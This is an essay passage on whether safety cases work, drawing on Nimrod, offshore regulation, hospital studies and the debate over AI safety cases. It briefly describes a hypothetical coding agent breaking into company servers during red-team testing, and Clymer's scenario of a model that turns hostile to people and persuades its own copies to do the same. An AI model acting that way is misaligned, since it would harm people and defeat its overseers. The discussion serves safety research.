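Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be short and written in-house with the help of front-line staff. He also wanted them renamed "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the new name was among the four it rejected, according to the military aviation regulator's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (UK MAA, 2014).

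### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose approach DeepMind's reviewers followed, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than poor workmanship, which is confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't.

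In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Students who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fitted. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong answer, because most students rarely tried a set that their own theory ruled out.

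Leveson proposes instead to assume that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could do harm. In the invented example, an author who wants to support C0 will look for a realistic network that M, the coding agent, fails to break into. An engineer who follows Leveson has a reason to look for the company network that M could most easily break into, and will soon find the servers with passwords in text files.

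Leveson also prefers that regulators prescribe a process. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, she wrote that a company following a required process doesn't choose which information to give the regulator, so confirmation bias can't affect what it submits (Leveson, 2014). This goes too far, because people following a process still have to make judgements. For example, Boeing followed the US certification process for the 737 MAX, but assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in its new flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

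Defenders of safety cases on the mailing list doubted that the bias was any worse under their system. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, if the problem was so serious, it didn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the US regulator. That comparison looks weaker after the 737 MAX, because Boeing's own staff did much of that approval work. A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems. If so, the format may matter less than Leveson thinks.

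A more practical reply is that authors can include the search for dangers in the safety case itself. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues, in response to Leveson, that a good case also covers why the system may be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise tell authors to guard against confirmation bias by looking hard for defeaters and recording how they resolved them. This would help, but the people attacking the argument would be those most committed to it, which is a good reason to have outsiders build counter-cases as well.

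Leveson has also suggested that the regulator may adopt the mindset of whoever presents the evidence, as Andrew Rae put it in the 2014 thread. If that happens, an independent reviewer is less independent than they appear. A reader following a clear argument may also not stop to think about what it leaves out.

### What research has measured

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) describe the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. All three are researchers at the University of York, which has probably done more than any other institution to develop safety cases. The main work they found, a 2017 NASA report, relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Accounts of successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Their review gives no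 figures for accidents prevented or for faults that reviewers found.

Research on opinions can't replace the missing evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) examines what safety experts think of the method, but even unanimous approval wouldn't show that fewer people died.

The best field study may be *What Can Safety Cases Offer for Patient Safety?* (Liberati et al., 2024), which drew on 143 interviews and 13 safety cases written by clinical teams in British hospitals. It describes what the teams learned and how hard the work was, but it had no comparison group and did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

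Accident statistics are a poor guide to whether safety cases work because disasters are rare. No fire or explosion on a British offshore platform has caused a loss of life comparable to Piper Alpha's in the 33 years since the safety case regulations took effect. Suppose that such disasters would otherwise happen once every 30 years on average. If the regulations did nothing, the chance of 33 years without one would be e^(−33/30), or about 33 percent. If they halved the risk, it would be about 58 percent. This record is therefore less than twice as likely if the regulations halved the risk as if they did nothing.

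At about the same time, responsibility for offshore safety also moved to a different regulator, and operators had to fit emergency valves to their pipelines. So even a clear fall in accidents would not show how much the safety cases had contributed.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study that would provide better evidence. It would compare aviation software projects that used a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards, or the records that an aviation standard requires. Researchers would ask how well each team understood the ways its software could fail, then count safety incidents over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for familiar technology, such as wheel brakes, but more for something new, such as an aircraft that taxis by itself. If that is right, frontier AI should benefit more than most fields. Habli and colleagues acknowledge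 that the study would be expensive and that industry might not fund it.

It is much easier to test whether safety cases help reviewers find faults. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in a set of evidence, then give half of the reviewers the evidence alone and the other half the same evidence with a structured argument. If 50 percent of reviewers would find the flaw without the argument and 70 percent would find it with the argument, about 93 reviewers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of skilled people, but an AI company could afford to hire them. The argument might also make reviewers less likely to find the flaw, as Leveson would expect.

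There is little evidence so far that safety cases make systems safer. This doesn't show that they fail, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that most other safety methods lack such evidence too. But their long use in industry isn't proof that they work.

### The dispute over frontier AI

This matters for Feakins and colleagues' criticism of AI safety cases. AI researchers justify the method by its use in dangerous industries, and Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the researchers leave out most of what those industries do. The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that the full method works either. Ibrahim Habli is likely to know this, since he co-wrote both this paper and the one from 2020.

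Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases start too late and leave out several steps that safety engineers take. Engineers begin with a consistent list of hazards and record what they did to remove or reduce each one. A named owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. AI safety cases tend to begin instead with a threshold for catastrophe, such as billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that figure; an engineer would list the goal as a hazard from the start.

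Feakins and colleagues also object to a suggestion by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues that a company's organisation and training culture are relevant mainly to safety cases for less capable systems. They think that the more capable a system is, the more its safety depends on the people around it. The Nimrod case supports this view. The aircraft's hazard list included H73, but listing a hazard doesn't help if nobody in the organisation reads the list.

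Feakins and colleagues give less helpful advice on the largest risks. They suggest that a principle from British safety law can help even where a model has a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a harm they say would appear to be infinite. The principle requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability justifies any expense, so the company could never stop. To apply the principle, somebody would first have to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

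Feakins and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss "risk cases". In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that regulators review arguments that a model is dangerous alongside the developer's argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have rejected risk cases. But after the Nimrod inquiry, the government rejected only a change of name, not the idea of making somebody argue that a system is unsafe, which is close to what Leveson wants.

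In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that would justify confidence in a model's behaviour. They add that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that the methods used for everyday systems don't scale up to provide it. A developer could therefore fix every omission that Feakins and colleagues list and still have an inadequate case.

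AI safety researchers also disagree about whether to write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, expects them to have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Clymer expects safety cases to help mainly by making the people who write them think more clearly, but he doubts that publishing complete ones is currently worth the work. He prefers reports that describe a model's risks without having to conclude that the model is safe.

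One reasonable objection to safety cases is that they take up staff time that could go to improving the safeguards. False assurance could be a worse problem. Suppose that, without a safety case, a company's staff would notice 60 percent of dangerous flaws in time. Preparing the safety case uncovers 30 percent of the flaws before release, but it also reassures the staff, who then notice only 40 percent of the rest. The company now misses 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, slightly more than the 40 percent it would have missed without a safety case. With these invented figures, the safety case has to uncover at least a third of the flaws to make up for the complacency it causes.

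Greenblatt expects safety cases to have little influence on what companies do, particularly the less responsible ones. Offshore operators couldn't run a platform until the regulator accepted their safety case, but developers in Europe and the United States can release a model without a regulator accepting one. If only careful developers write safety cases, they may well have fewer accidents, but they would probably have had fewer anyway.

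### When documents become the target

Regulators and managers can count pages, tests and closed hazards more easily than they can judge an argument. If they reward those counts, staff have a reason to increase them. Haddon-Cave found that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor". Some of the diagrams he saw were yards long. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls the result a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

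Suppose the company with the coding agent M measures its safety team's thoroughness by the number of hazards in the safety case. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend four hours on each of ten hazards. If the team adds 190 trivial ones, such as M deleting a temporary file, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each, so the document looks more thorough but serious hazards get less review.

A team can also easily raise M's test score without making M safer. If M passes eight of ten safety tests, its pass rate is 80 percent. If the team adds 90 tests that it knows M will pass, the rate rises to 98 percent. M still fails the same two tests, which may be the only ones that resemble an attack.

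The most dangerous target is one for closing hazards, because the quickest way to close a hazard is to call it tolerable. The Nimrod team did that to H73, although Haddon-Cave blamed complacency, not a target. Similarly, the tester who said that the company's real servers have passwords in text files created an open item, and a manager who has to report zero open items by a deadline has a reason not to want such findings.

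Companies can at least choose measures that are harder to satisfy by producing documents, such as how many times the safety case led someone to change the system or refuse to use it. A long document that has never changed a decision probably does little for safety. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, says that rigorous thinking matters more than the diagram.

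### Gaps that authors found by writing

Some authors do learn of dangers by writing a safety case. The hospital teams that Liberati and colleagues studied were experienced, but they noticed some hazards in the treatment they gave every day only when they had to set out, step by step, why a patient would be safe.

Clymer reports a similar experience with AI. While working out what a full safety case would need, he began to think about failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. He imagines a model that very occasionally becomes hostile to people and then persuades other copies with the same argument that persuaded it. The usual safety case would count each copy's failure as a separate, unlikely event, so its author would badly underestimate the chance of many copies failing together. Clymer concluded that developers might need a mixture of models that don't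 share flaws, and he doubts he would have considered this without thinking about safety cases.

Hazards can remain after they are found. The hospital teams found some that front-line staff could not fix, and a few that even the hospital's board seemed unable to fix. The hospitals' leaders also had to decide whether to spend money on dangers that had not yet hurt anyone when other problems already had.
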